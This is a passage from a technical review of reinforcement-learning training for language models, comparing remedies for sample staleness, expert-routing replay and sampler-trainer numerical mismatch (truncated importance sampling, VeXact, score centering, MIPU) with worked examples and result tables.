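Zheng and colleagues, also at Qwen, tested these methods on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base in runs totaling hundreds of thousands of processor-hours. They trained on 4,096 mathematics problems with verified answers, with 1,024 responses per update and up to 32,768 tokens per response. They tested on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. To make the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer large, they used 8-bit numbers in the sampler and 16-bit numbers in the trainer.

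Their algorithm is close to the first-order approximation. It weights each token by its full ratio, capped at 5, but uses only the part due to staleness to decide which tokens to clip. It also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

With one update per batch, the samples are never stale, so importance weights only have to correct for the mismatch. This setup was the most stable and reached the best scores. Without the correction, entropy fell sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve the scores or prevent the collapse when the correction was missing.

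Zheng and colleagues then sampled two, four or eight times as many responses per batch and split each batch into that many updates. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or replay. R2 worked better than R3 with two updates per batch, but with four or eight, R3 worked better and R2 could not keep training stable. A plausible explanation is that R3's benefit outweighs its bias only when samples are stale.

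The stable runs reached similar peak scores regardless of how many updates they made per batch, so extra updates mainly save time. In a separate test with a smaller model, fine-tuning on data from three different AI models before reinforcement learning also made little difference to the final result. These results come from one type of task, run at a numerical precision chosen to be difficult, so the point at which R3 overtakes R2 may differ elsewhere.

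### The contradictory evidence on R3

Ma and colleagues found large gains from R3 even with one update per batch. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and a fine-tuned version of it for up to 180 steps. The table gives each run's best average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2%, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7%, collapsed at step 105 |
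| GRPO with importance correction | 66.2%, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2% |
| GRPO with R3 | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| GRPO with both | 70.1% | 69.2% |

The base model's results partly agree with those of Zheng and colleagues, since adding R3 to the importance correction made no difference. The findings conflict in that R3 without the correction was stable here but failed rapidly in the Qwen experiments, and that the correction alone was not enough for the fine-tuned model.

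Zheng and colleagues suggest that 180 steps may have been too few to reveal the problem, and point out that Ma and colleagues used 16-bit numbers in the sampler. The difference in precision could explain much of the conflict. R3 makes the sampler and trainer use the same experts, but the two still round differently within each expert, and an 8-bit sampler rounds much more coarsely than a 16-bit one. Run length is a weaker explanation, because the Qwen experiments collapsed rapidly, but 180 steps are too few to show whether R3 alone would have stayed stable for thousands.

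R3 also helped on a software engineering task, where GRPO alone collapsed after about 90 steps with a best score of 31.8%, while GRPO with R3 remained stable and reached 38.6%. Freezing the router's weights instead did not prevent collapse, which occurred at around step 120.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that GSPO makes replay unnecessary because the probability of a whole response changes less abruptly than the probability of a single token. Ma and colleagues' results only partly support this. With eight updates per batch, GSPO stayed stable for 180 steps and scored 66.8%, and adding R3 raised the score to 69.0%. With four updates per batch and a model fine-tuned for reasoning, GSPO collapsed at step 90, but GRPO with R3 did not.

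The slowdown from R3 depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured about 3%. *Relax* (2026) reports 32% in one widely used system and 1.9% in its own. R3 reduced the mismatch by about 38% in both systems, but the reward followed the same path with and without R3. A smaller mismatch therefore does not always produce a better model, particularly if the run was already stable.

### Predicting the next set of experts

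When each batch is used for several updates, the recorded experts gradually become out of date. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small predictor to each router that learns how the router's choices are likely to change during those updates. The model uses the predicted experts when recording the route, and the trainer replays them, so experts that are about to become active can start learning earlier.

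| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 41.9% |

*Average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on four mathematics tests.*

The gains over R2 were much smaller for two other models: 1.2 to 3.4 points for Moonlight-16B-A3B and less than one point for OLMoE-1B-7B. The comparison methods may also have performed unusually poorly on the Qwen model. GRPO reached only 31.0% on AIME 2024 with two updates per batch, while Ma and colleagues' GRPO run reached 50.6% with the same base model before collapsing. The two runs are not directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues used different training data and one update per batch, but PR²'s advantage could be smaller in a better-tuned setup.

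The routing measurements support the same conclusion. At the end of training with two updates per batch, the replayed experts exactly matched the current router's choice in 88.8% of cases with R2 and 91.5% with PR². This improvement of 2.7 percentage points is a small one to explain a nine-point gain in accuracy.

### The disagreement over CISPO

Zheng and colleagues criticise CISPO for never removing a token from the update. They did not test CISPO itself, but their runs without clipping were similar because they capped each token's weight at 5 and let every token contribute. Those runs collapsed with both two and four updates per batch.

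Khatri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and made CISPO part of ScaleRL, their recommended combination of training methods. In their initial comparison, CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher estimated final accuracy than DAPO. CISPO worked about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Changing GSPO's bounds also made little difference once they were the right size, but several GSPO runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

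CISPO's advantage over DAPO was smaller within the full recipe. Replacing CISPO with DAPO gave about the same final accuracy, though training was less efficient. The argument for using CISPO in that recipe is that it needs less tuning.

The type of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, because ScaleRL trained Scout for 7,100 steps without instability and MiniMax-M1 is also a mixture of experts. Numerical precision is a more likely explanation. Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer in 32-bit numbers in both the sampler and the trainer, whereas the Qwen experiments used an 8-bit sampler. A large mismatch between sampler and trainer gives some tokens more extreme ratios, and CISPO caps the weight of those tokens but still trains on them.

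Zheng and colleagues' other two objections are less damaging to ScaleRL. One is that the original CISPO does not correct for the mismatch between sampler and trainer. ScaleRL's ratio includes that correction because it compares the trainer's probability directly with the sampler's. They also object to length normalisation, but their experiment divided each response's loss by its own length, which gives tokens in long responses less weight. CISPO divides by the total length of all responses to the prompt, so every token in those responses has the same weight.

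No experiment has yet compared CISPO with token clipping on the same mixture-of-experts model at both high and low precision. Until one does, CISPO is a reasonable choice when the sampler and trainer agree closely, and clipping with replay is safer when they do not.

### Choosing between speed and staleness

Sampling is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and a batch is not finished until its longest response is. More processors can generate more responses at once, but they do little to shorten the wait for the longest one. Making several updates per batch reduces the waiting time per update.

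Suppose sampling takes 100 seconds regardless of the batch size, and each update takes 20 seconds.

| Updates per batch | Seconds per update | Age of the oldest samples, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 1 |
| 4 | 45 | 3 |
| 8 | 32.5 | 7 |

Going from one update per batch to two saves 50 seconds per update. The last doubling saves only 12.5 seconds and more than doubles the age of the oldest samples. If one update per batch is too slow, two is a sensible first step.

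Asynchronous training removes more of the waiting by sampling and updating at the same time. Khatri and colleagues typically used 64 processors for sampling and 16 for training. In their preferred method, PipelineRL, the samplers receive new weights after every update and use them to continue unfinished responses. The end of a long response can therefore come from a newer model than its beginning. The trainer pauses if it gets more than a set number of updates ahead of the samplers.

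PipelineRL reached a given accuracy with much less computation than sampling a large batch and splitting it into eight updates. Khatri and colleagues attribute this to less idle time and fresher samples. It is unclear whether PipelineRL also improves final accuracy, because their main comparison found similar results for both methods but their appendix describes a difference.

Changing the weights in the middle of a response complicates R3. After an update, the sampler normally reprocesses the text written so far with the new weights, which can select different experts for the earlier tokens. The trainer then has to use the old experts to match how the model wrote those tokens, but the new ones to match how it continued from them. Ma and colleagues describe three ways to keep the trainer and sampler consistent. The trainer can process the two parts separately, which takes more computation.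 The sampler can replay the old experts when it reprocesses the text, which is harder to program. The sampler can also keep its old internal results instead of reprocessing the text, which is simple and fast but may make the rest of the response worse.

For PipelineRL, Khatri and colleagues found that limits of four and eight updates worked equally well, and chose eight. The limit affects speed only when the trainer reaches it. If the trainer rarely pauses with a limit of four, raising it would save almost no time and would let older samples into training.

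## Making the sampling and training software agree

The sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token, even when developers limit staleness and the size of each update. This training-inference mismatch comes from the software rather than from learning, so developers can eliminate it, but doing so slows the sampler. Many correct for it instead, with methods that differ in how much compute they need and how much bias they leave.

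### Where the mismatch comes from

Samplers such as vLLM and trainers such as FSDP have their own kernels, the small programs that run operations like matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Two mathematically equivalent kernels can still round differently.

One reason the sampling and training software can disagree is that they add numbers in different orders. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format whose only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1, and then adding 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 and 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and then adding the other 0.5 gives 2.5 again, so the total is rounded to 2.

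Even a single kernel can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, because the way it splits long sums into blocks depends on the amount of work. The sampler adds one token at a time to a changing number of responses, while the trainer processes whole responses at once. The same kernel can therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities.

Coarser number formats make these differences larger. Neighbouring values differ by up to 0.8% in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and by up to 0.1% in FP16, another 16-bit format. Many samplers use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that with an 8-bit sampler and a BF16 trainer, the mismatch grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Using the same 8-bit format in both programs removed the part of the mismatch caused by quantization (rounding numbers to a coarser format).

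Some of the mismatch is simpler to fix. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM did not return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling, so they wrote a patch to make it return them. They also found tokens that the sampler gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave a probability of 0.

The sampling and training programs assign nearly the same probability to most tokens. In one response, Qwen3-8B generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers" during sampling, and the two programs' probabilities were close for most of these words. After "states", however, the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon and a new line.

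Less probable tokens are more exposed to error. Suppose rounding changes each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, by at most ε. To a first approximation, the logarithm of a token's probability p then changes by at most

2(1 − p)ε

With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.001 for a token with 99% probability and 0.099 for one with 1% probability. *Taming the Tail* (2025) proves a bound of this form and adds that the errors on sampled rare tokens are systematically biased. The sampler picks a token more often when it overestimates the token's probability, so the trainer tends to give sampled rare tokens lower probabilities than the sampler did. The paper proposes leaving the least probable tokens out of the training objective, which replaces a large bias with a small, bounded one.

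### Removing the mismatch with VeXact

The VeXact sampler reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. It uses the trainer's model code and its batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares VeXact with vLLM in otherwise identical runs.

The largest comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the DAPO mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Training used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, with one update per batch, so neither staleness nor clipping could obscure the effect. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas with VeXact it kept improving and reached 0.753. Validation rewards on AIME 2024 problems followed the same pattern.

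Exact arithmetic also makes the sampler and the trainer use the same experts, so this experiment does not separate the effects of rounding and expert routing. A second comparison used Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts. The vLLM run again became unstable in both reward and gradients, and the VeXact run was much more stable. Rounding differences can therefore destabilise training even in a model without expert routing.

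### Why two common ways of handling the old probabilities fail

GRPO normally makes several updates per batch, and its importance ratio is calculated using each token's probability before the first update. Two common ways to get this probability are recomputation and bypass. In recomputation, the trainer processes the responses again under the old weights and uses its own probabilities. In bypass, it uses the probabilities that the sampler recorded.

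The VeXact experiments tested both with Qwen3-1.7B and four updates per batch.

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero by about step 1,665 |
| vLLM with bypass | Fell to about 0.4 without reaching zero |

VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds. Comparisons on the DAPO problems and with a small Llama model also supported the result.

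Recomputing the old probabilities with the trainer leaves the sampler's probabilities out of the correction. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.52 and the trainer gives it 0.50. Before the first update, the ratio is 0.50/0.50 = 1, so the token is treated as if the trainer had sampled it. In measurements, recomputation shifted the loss more for tokens in bad responses (negative advantage) than in good ones (positive advantage), so the errors did not cancel.

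With bypass, the ratio is 0.50/0.52 = 0.96, which is the correct weight for that token. But clipping then applies to the mismatch as well as to the update. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.13, the ratio starts at 1.3, above the usual bound of 1.2, so in a good response the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

The VeXact study explains the failure of bypass differently. The gradient improves the trainer's version of the policy, and some of that improvement may depend on numerical details that the sampler does not share. To test this, the study checked whether updates raised token probabilities in good responses and lowered them in bad ones. In the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprisingly low, since all tokens share the same weights and an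 update for one can easily disturb another.

KL estimates gave no early warning under recomputation. The two common estimators use the importance ratio r:

K1 = −log r and K3 = (r − 1) − log r

Under recomputation, both the numerator and the denominator of r come from the trainer, so the estimates measure only how far the trainer has moved from its earlier version. They stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Under bypass, where the denominator comes from the sampler, both estimates rose noticeably. Detecting mismatch requires comparing the trainer's probabilities with those the sampler recorded.

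### Truncated importance sampling and sequence rejection

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling for this problem in August 2025. It keeps recomputation but multiplies each token's loss by a correction weight:

min( π_old / μ_old, c )

Here π_old is the trainer's probability under the old weights, μ_old is the sampler's, and c is a cap, often 2. Unless the cap applies, multiplying this weight by the recomputed ratio π_new / π_old gives π_new / μ_old, the same ratio as in bypass. Clipping acts only on π_new / π_old, so the mismatch can no longer push a token outside the clipping bounds. The workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this method stabilises training even with a heavily quantized sampler.

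Sequence rejection drops a response if the sampler and the trainer assign it probabilities that differ too much. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) helped popularise this approach after four runs failed at ByteDance. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools, using 1,024 responses per step. In each, the gradients exploded after steady learning. The usual fixes did not help, and runs with one update per batch failed too, which led the group to suspect the software. They have since corrected several derivations and readings of figures in the original post and limited the post's claims to the runs that support them. DeepSeek adopted a form of the group's sequence rejection for its V3.2 model.

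Li and Liu (2025) recommend truncating the whole-response weight. The truncated weight is a compromise between token weights, whose bias can grow with the square of the response length, and exact whole-response weights, whose variance can grow exponentially.

The VeXact experiments compared several combinations of corrections with the matched run. Rejection worked better when it was based only on the mismatch, π_old / μ_old, than when it used the full ratio, π_new / μ_old, which also includes the policy's change during the updates. Adding truncated token weights brought the reward curve closest to VeXact's. Using K1 or K3 to measure disagreement made little difference.

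The combined correction nearly matched the run without mismatch, even though, like bypass, it improves the trainer's version of the policy. This weakens the study's explanation for why bypass failed. Extreme tokens and misplaced clipping are therefore more likely causes, at least for this model.

The published formula adds K3 over all tokens and rejects a response if the total exceeds 0.001, but the software probably uses an average. If the two programs' probabilities differed by 1% on every token, each token would contribute 0.00005, and a 1,000-token response would total 0.05. A limit of 0.001 on the sum would reject almost every long response. Anyone reproducing the result should check how the software calculates the rejection score.

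### Distillation towards a moving teacher

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, but rounding differences can ruin reinforcement learning. To find out why, Marek and Ryabinin separately varied the sign of the rewards and whether the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's new weights. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown arithmetic puzzles and added small random changes to the sampler's weights to create a controlled mismatch.

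| Rewards | Offline: the sampler never changes | Online: the sampler follows the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | Stable | Least stable |
| Group-centred, so both positive and negative | Unstable | Most stable |

Offline training also failed with purely negative rewards, probably because the loss can keep falling forever as the probability of a bad token approaches zero. In online training, the model soon stops sampling such tokens, which limits the damage.

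The online failure with positive rewards needs another explanation. Training on successful responses is a form of distillation, in which a student model (here, the trainer) learns to imitate a teacher model (the sampler). The student can match the teacher offline, where the teacher is fixed, but online the teacher is a slightly distorted copy of the student and changes whenever the student does.

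The mathematics considers one position in a response. Let p be the trainer's next-token probabilities, q the sampler's, s = ∇ log p the gradient for the sampled token, and R the reward. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the expected update is

E_q[R · s] = E_q[R] · s̄ + Cov_q(R, s), where s̄ = Σ q · ∇ log p

Marek and Ryabinin call the first term drift and the second signal. The signal depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. The drift depends only on the average reward, and its direction s̄ is the update that would make the trainer imitate the sampler. If p and q are equal, s̄ = Σ p · ∇ log p = ∇ Σ p = ∇1 = 0, and the drift is zero.

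Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.50, the sampler gives it 0.52, and every response earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the signal is zero. Sampling A pushes A's logit up by 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and sampling B pushes it down by 0.50. The expected push is

0.52 × 0.50 − 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.02

With a fixed sampler, the push falls to zero once the trainer also gives A a probability of 0.52. If the sampler instead copies the trainer after every step and again overestimates A's probability by 0.02, the push is 0.02 at every step. The table uses a learning rate of 1 for the logit.

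| Steps | Trainer's probability of A, fixed sampler | Trainer's probability of A, sampler copied every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The constant gap of 0.02 is a simplification. If the sampler's error were a constant offset in the logit, the push would shrink to about 0.007 when the trainer's probability reached 0.90. But it would never change direction, so the trainer would still move towards certainty about A, though more slowly.

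Group-centred rewards would remove the drift in the example, because equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero. They only reduce it in a real problem, where some positions are more promising than others. Suppose half of all responses succeed, but the success rate is 80% after a good first step and 20% after a mistake. The average advantage is then +0.3 after the good step and −0.3 after the mistake. The same mismatch of 0.02 therefore pushes the trainer towards the sampler by 0.006 after the good step and away from it by 0.006 after the mistake, even if A and B are synonyms.

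This account also explains why a small mismatch can take hundreds of steps to do visible damage. Marek and Ryabinin point to conflicting reports from other groups. One group found 8-bit sampling stable with only a token-level correction, while another saw runs diverge with 16-bit sampling. Both results are possible if drift accumulates and the runs differ in length.

### Score centering

Score centering subtracts the average direction s̄ from the gradient of the sampled token. In the two-token example, sampling A now pushes A's logit by 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, and sampling B pushes A's logit by −0.50 − 0.02 = −0.52. The expected push is 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.

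Exact importance sampling would also cancel the drift, by weighting A by 0.50/0.52 and B by 0.50/0.48. But rare tokens can have very large weights, and capping those weights leaves some of the drift in place. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.03 and the sampler gives it 0.01. The correct weight is 3, and a cap of 2 leaves a drift of about −0.010 on the token's logit, half the original −0.020. Score centering needs no cap, because the amount it subtracts does not depend on which token is sampled.

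Calculating s̄ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3 models that is about 152,000 numbers per position, or about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore stored only the 128 largest probabilities at each position and filled in the rest by rescaling the trainer's distribution. This worked as well as the full calculation in all their tests and changed the running time by less than 1%.

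One study compared correction methods on the same basic policy gradient, with one update per batch. The tests added artificial offsets of three sizes to the sampler's weights for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the smallest offset but collapsed at the two larger ones, at about steps 180 and 40. Only score centering, alone or combined with importance sampling, remained stable at the largest offset.

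For a more realistic test, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with three levels of sampler quantization. The key-value cache in the table is the sampler's record of earlier tokens.

| Sampler | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58%, stable | About the same | About the same |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit floating-point key-value cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
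| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer key-value cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

*Accuracy on the training problems.*

Score centering had a large advantage only in the last case, where the final accuracy was still far below the 58% of the mildly quantized run. The responses were also short, at most 1,024 tokens, which may explain why the 8-bit sampler needed no correction here. Zheng and colleagues' runs with an 8-bit sampler and responses of up to 32,768 tokens collapsed without a correction. Marek and Ryabinin used severe quantization as a substitute for long training with a mild mismatch, but no long run has yet confirmed that the substitution is valid.

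The methods ranked differently under staleness. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model's sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, the best approach combined score centering with either truncated importance sampling or masked importance sampling, which drops tokens whose importance weights are outside a range. Training with PPO or DAPO clipping also avoided collapse under staleness, but it collapsed under quantization and artificial offsets. This supports treating mismatch and staleness as separate problems.

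### Keeping the trainer close to the sampler

Score centering removes the drift, but the remaining signal still comes from the sampler's responses. A token looks valuable if the sampler usually succeeds after writing it. Once the trainer has changed a lot, it might continue differently after the same token and get a different result.

Bai, Ye and colleagues (*Regularized Score Centering*, 2026) address this by adding a penalty on the KL divergence of the trainer from the sampler at each token. The reference is the policy that produced the data, so unlike a frozen reference model, it changes whenever the sampler receives new weights.

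The penalty changed final accuracy on mathematics by less than one point for an 8-billion-parameter model whose sampler received new weights every 64 updates. It had a larger effect when the sampler's weights were more out of date. On Countdown, with the longest interval between new weights, the penalty combined with truncated importance sampling raised the final reward by about 65 percentage points over score centering alone.

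Gains were also larger on tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over three runs. All methods used the same interval of 64 updates.

| Task | Importance sampling with PPO clipping | Score centering | Score centering and truncated weights | The same, with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 74.8 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 74.8 |
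| TextWorld (cooking game) | 99.7 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI (navigation) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Crafter (survival game) | 9.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Craftax (survival game) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The method tied with PPO clipping on WebShop, although Bai and colleagues describe it as best on all six tasks. Its clearest gains were on BabyAI and Crafter. Score centering without the penalty often did worse than PPO clipping, so its success on short mathematics problems does not carry over to long interactions with stale data.

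In software engineering, the penalty raised the score for score centering with truncated weights from 36.0% to 54.5% at the higher of two learning rates, but lowered it from 59.1% to 54.8% at half that rate. Each result came from one run. Halving the learning rate therefore helped more than adding the penalty. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly finds that smaller updates can suppress the mismatch itself, which is the basis for learning-rate schedules that respond to warning signs.

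Bai and colleagues also disagree with Marek and Ryabinin about the approximation based on the 128 most probable tokens. Bai and colleagues estimated s̄ by drawing 32 to 128 extra tokens from the sampler's distribution at each position, which is unbiased and needs no further responses. Every version scored higher than the top-128 approximation at the end of training. Their mathematics runs allowed responses 16 times as long, so a small bias could add up over more positions, but they made only one run per method.

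### Judging an update by what the sampler does with it

The sampler's version of the policy is the one that writes the answers, both in training and usually after release. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that training should therefore improve that version directly, a principle they call monotonic inference policy improvement (MIPI). If J(μ) is the sampler's average reward and J(π) the trainer's, the sampler's improvement in one step is

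J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(μ_old)]

The second bracket is what an update with truncated importance sampling tries to increase. The first is the reward gained or lost when the new weights move from the trainer to the sampler, and ordinary training ignores it. Liang and colleagues' algorithm, MIPU, adds a test for it:

1. The trainer makes an update with truncated importance sampling and copies the new weights to the sampler.
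2. The sampler answers a batch of validation problems, and the program calculates each response's group-relative advantage.
3. For each response, the program takes the geometric mean of the ratios between the trainer's and the sampler's token probabilities. It multiplies this by the advantage, averages over the responses and reverses the sign.
4. If the result is below a tolerance −c, the program restores the previous weights and optimiser state.

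Suppose a good response has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.02, and a bad one has an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.99. The result is −(1.02 − 0.99)/2 = −0.015. It is negative because the trainer assigns the good response a higher probability than the sampler does, and the bad response a lower one. An improvement calculated from the trainer's probabilities may therefore not appear in the sampler's responses.

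The test cannot detect every bad update. If the sampler and the trainer agreed exactly, every ratio would be 1, the advantages would cancel and the result would be zero. MIPU would then accept the update even if it had made both versions of the policy worse. Liang and colleagues say the procedure does not guarantee steady improvement.

They tested it with 8-bit samplers on five mathematics benchmarks.

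| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Stable to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% | No |
| Masked importance sampling | 63.4% | 51.7% | No |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% | No |
| MIPU | 66.7% | 54.0% | Yes |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, truncated importance sampling alone scored 65.4% and the acceptance test alone scored 62.8%. The gain in accuracy therefore required both, but the acceptance test alone prevented collapse. To check whether the test worked only by reducing the number of updates, Liang and colleagues compared it with random rejection. Training still collapsed when 67.0% of updates were rejected at random, but it remained stable with the test, which rejected 53.5%. The method wastes the computation spent on rejected updates, and every update requires a batch of validation responses.

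### Objective-level hacking as a rival explanation

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that the mismatch often grows during training. Fixed differences in rounding do not explain this growth, so something must move the model's weights to a region where rounding matters more. They argue that any systematic distortion of the weight given to each token adds a false term to the training objective, which training then optimises. They call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. The mismatch is one source of distortion, and token clipping is another.

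In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B with four updates per batch, truncated importance sampling slowed the growth of the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, even though it leaves the arithmetic of both unchanged. This suggests that the biased objective had been driving part of the growth. Tighter token clipping made the mismatch grow faster, while GSPO, which clips whole responses, showed no such growth.

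The comparison with GSPO is weak evidence against token clipping, because the two algorithms also weight tokens differently. A more direct experiment modified GSPO by multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow again, faster with larger multipliers, and accuracy declined. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the mismatch grow. Multiplying every token's weight by independent random noise with an average of 1 did not, so bias seems to matter more than variance.

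Drift offers a simple explanation for these results, even with no initial mismatch. Suppose a token has a probability of 5%, its weight is 1.2, and all other tokens have a weight of 1. With a constant advantage of 1, the expected push on its logit is

0.05 × 1.2 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.0095

The push would be zero if both weights were 1. Reducing the token's weight to 0.8 reverses the push, and random noise with an average of 1 leaves it at zero on average. The injected distortion creates the same kind of reward-independent push that Marek and Ryabinin found under mismatch, so the two accounts overlap. Subtracting the average weighted gradient would remove this push, but neither group tested whether this stops the mismatch from growing in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

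The accounts differ more over clipping. In the VeXact experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained stably using GRPO with ordinary token clipping once the mismatch was gone, so clipping alone did not make training unstable. Mixtures of experts may be more sensitive. Dong and colleagues measured mismatch as the standard deviation of the token ratios. Over the same number of updates, it rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a 7-billion-parameter model without experts and from 0.014 to 0.027 in a 30-billion-parameter mixture. If the token errors were independent, the increase in the mixture would raise the variance of the exact weight for an 8,000-token response from about 4 to about 290.

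The evidence does not justify abandoning clipping, since Zheng and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs collapsed without it when they made several updates per batch. A better test would be to train a mixture-of-experts model using GRPO with VeXact. If the run deteriorated with token clipping but not with response clipping, token clipping would be an independent cause of instability.

### Choosing a remedy

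| Remedy | Extra cost | Remaining bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | The sampler's probability for each chosen token | Some drift on tokens above the cap, and no correction for earlier tokens | Helps in several systems but fails under severe mismatch |
| Sequence rejection | Discarded responses | Under-represents responses with large mismatch, which are often long | Close to VeXact in a 1.7-billion-parameter model when combined with truncated weights |
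| FP16 in both programs | Little extra computation, but the narrower range of values needs care | A smaller mismatch | Two groups reported better stability than with BF16 |
| Batch-invariant kernels and shared model code | Slower sampling and much engineering work | None from arithmetic, though staleness remains | Direct comparisons with models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Score centering | 128 probabilities per position, or extra token draws | Relies on how the sampler continues each response | Best under severe quantization with short responses, weaker with stale data |
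| MIPU | Validation responses after every update, and rejected updates | Can accept updates that harm both versions of the policy | Stable in two models of up to 4 billion parameters |

Matching the number formats is a good first step because it reduces the mismatch for every token without discarding data. FP16 is attractive where the trainer supports it. Marek and Ryabinin note that it greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. FP16's largest value is about 65,000, far below BF16's, and very small gradients can round to zero, so the trainer usually has to rescale the loss.

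Truncated importance sampling with sequence rejection is the most practical correction for ordinary 16-bit runs, because it came close to the matched result and needs few software changes. Score centering is worth trying when the sampler must use very low precision. With old data or long interactions, the evidence favours adding importance weights and a penalty for moving away from the sampler. MIPU is harder to justify for large models until someone has measured whether its extra sampling takes less compute than a more accurate sampler.

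Developers who find batch-invariant kernels too slow for a full run can still use them to diagnose a failing one. They can restart the run twice from a checkpoint saved before the decline, once with the usual sampler and once with a sampler that matches the training software exactly. Comparing the two restarts shows whether mismatch is still causing the damage. If both fail, the weights may already be damaged, or the rewards or the updates may be the cause.

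## Keeping the model varied and close to its starting point

Even with correct rewards, fresh samples and matching software, a model's responses usually become more alike as reinforcement learning proceeds. The model learns only from groups in which some responses score better than others, so a run that loses too much variety stops improving. Developers respond by limiting updates that reduce entropy, choosing prompts to which the model still gives conflicting answers, or keeping the model close to a reference model.

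### Why correct rewards reduce variety

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 30%, and gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct methods have an advantage of +0.1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −0.9. In the simplest case, where every response has its own logit, the expected update to each logit is proportional to the response's probability times its advantage. The table uses a learning rate of 1.

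| Response | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | +0.1 | +0.06 | 61.4% |
| Method B | 30% | +0.1 | +0.03 | 29.8% |
| Wrong answer | 10% | −0.9 | −0.09 | 8.8% |

Method B becomes less likely even though it is always correct. The model samples method A twice as often, so training reinforces A twice as much, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.

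Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule for such a policy:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · A)

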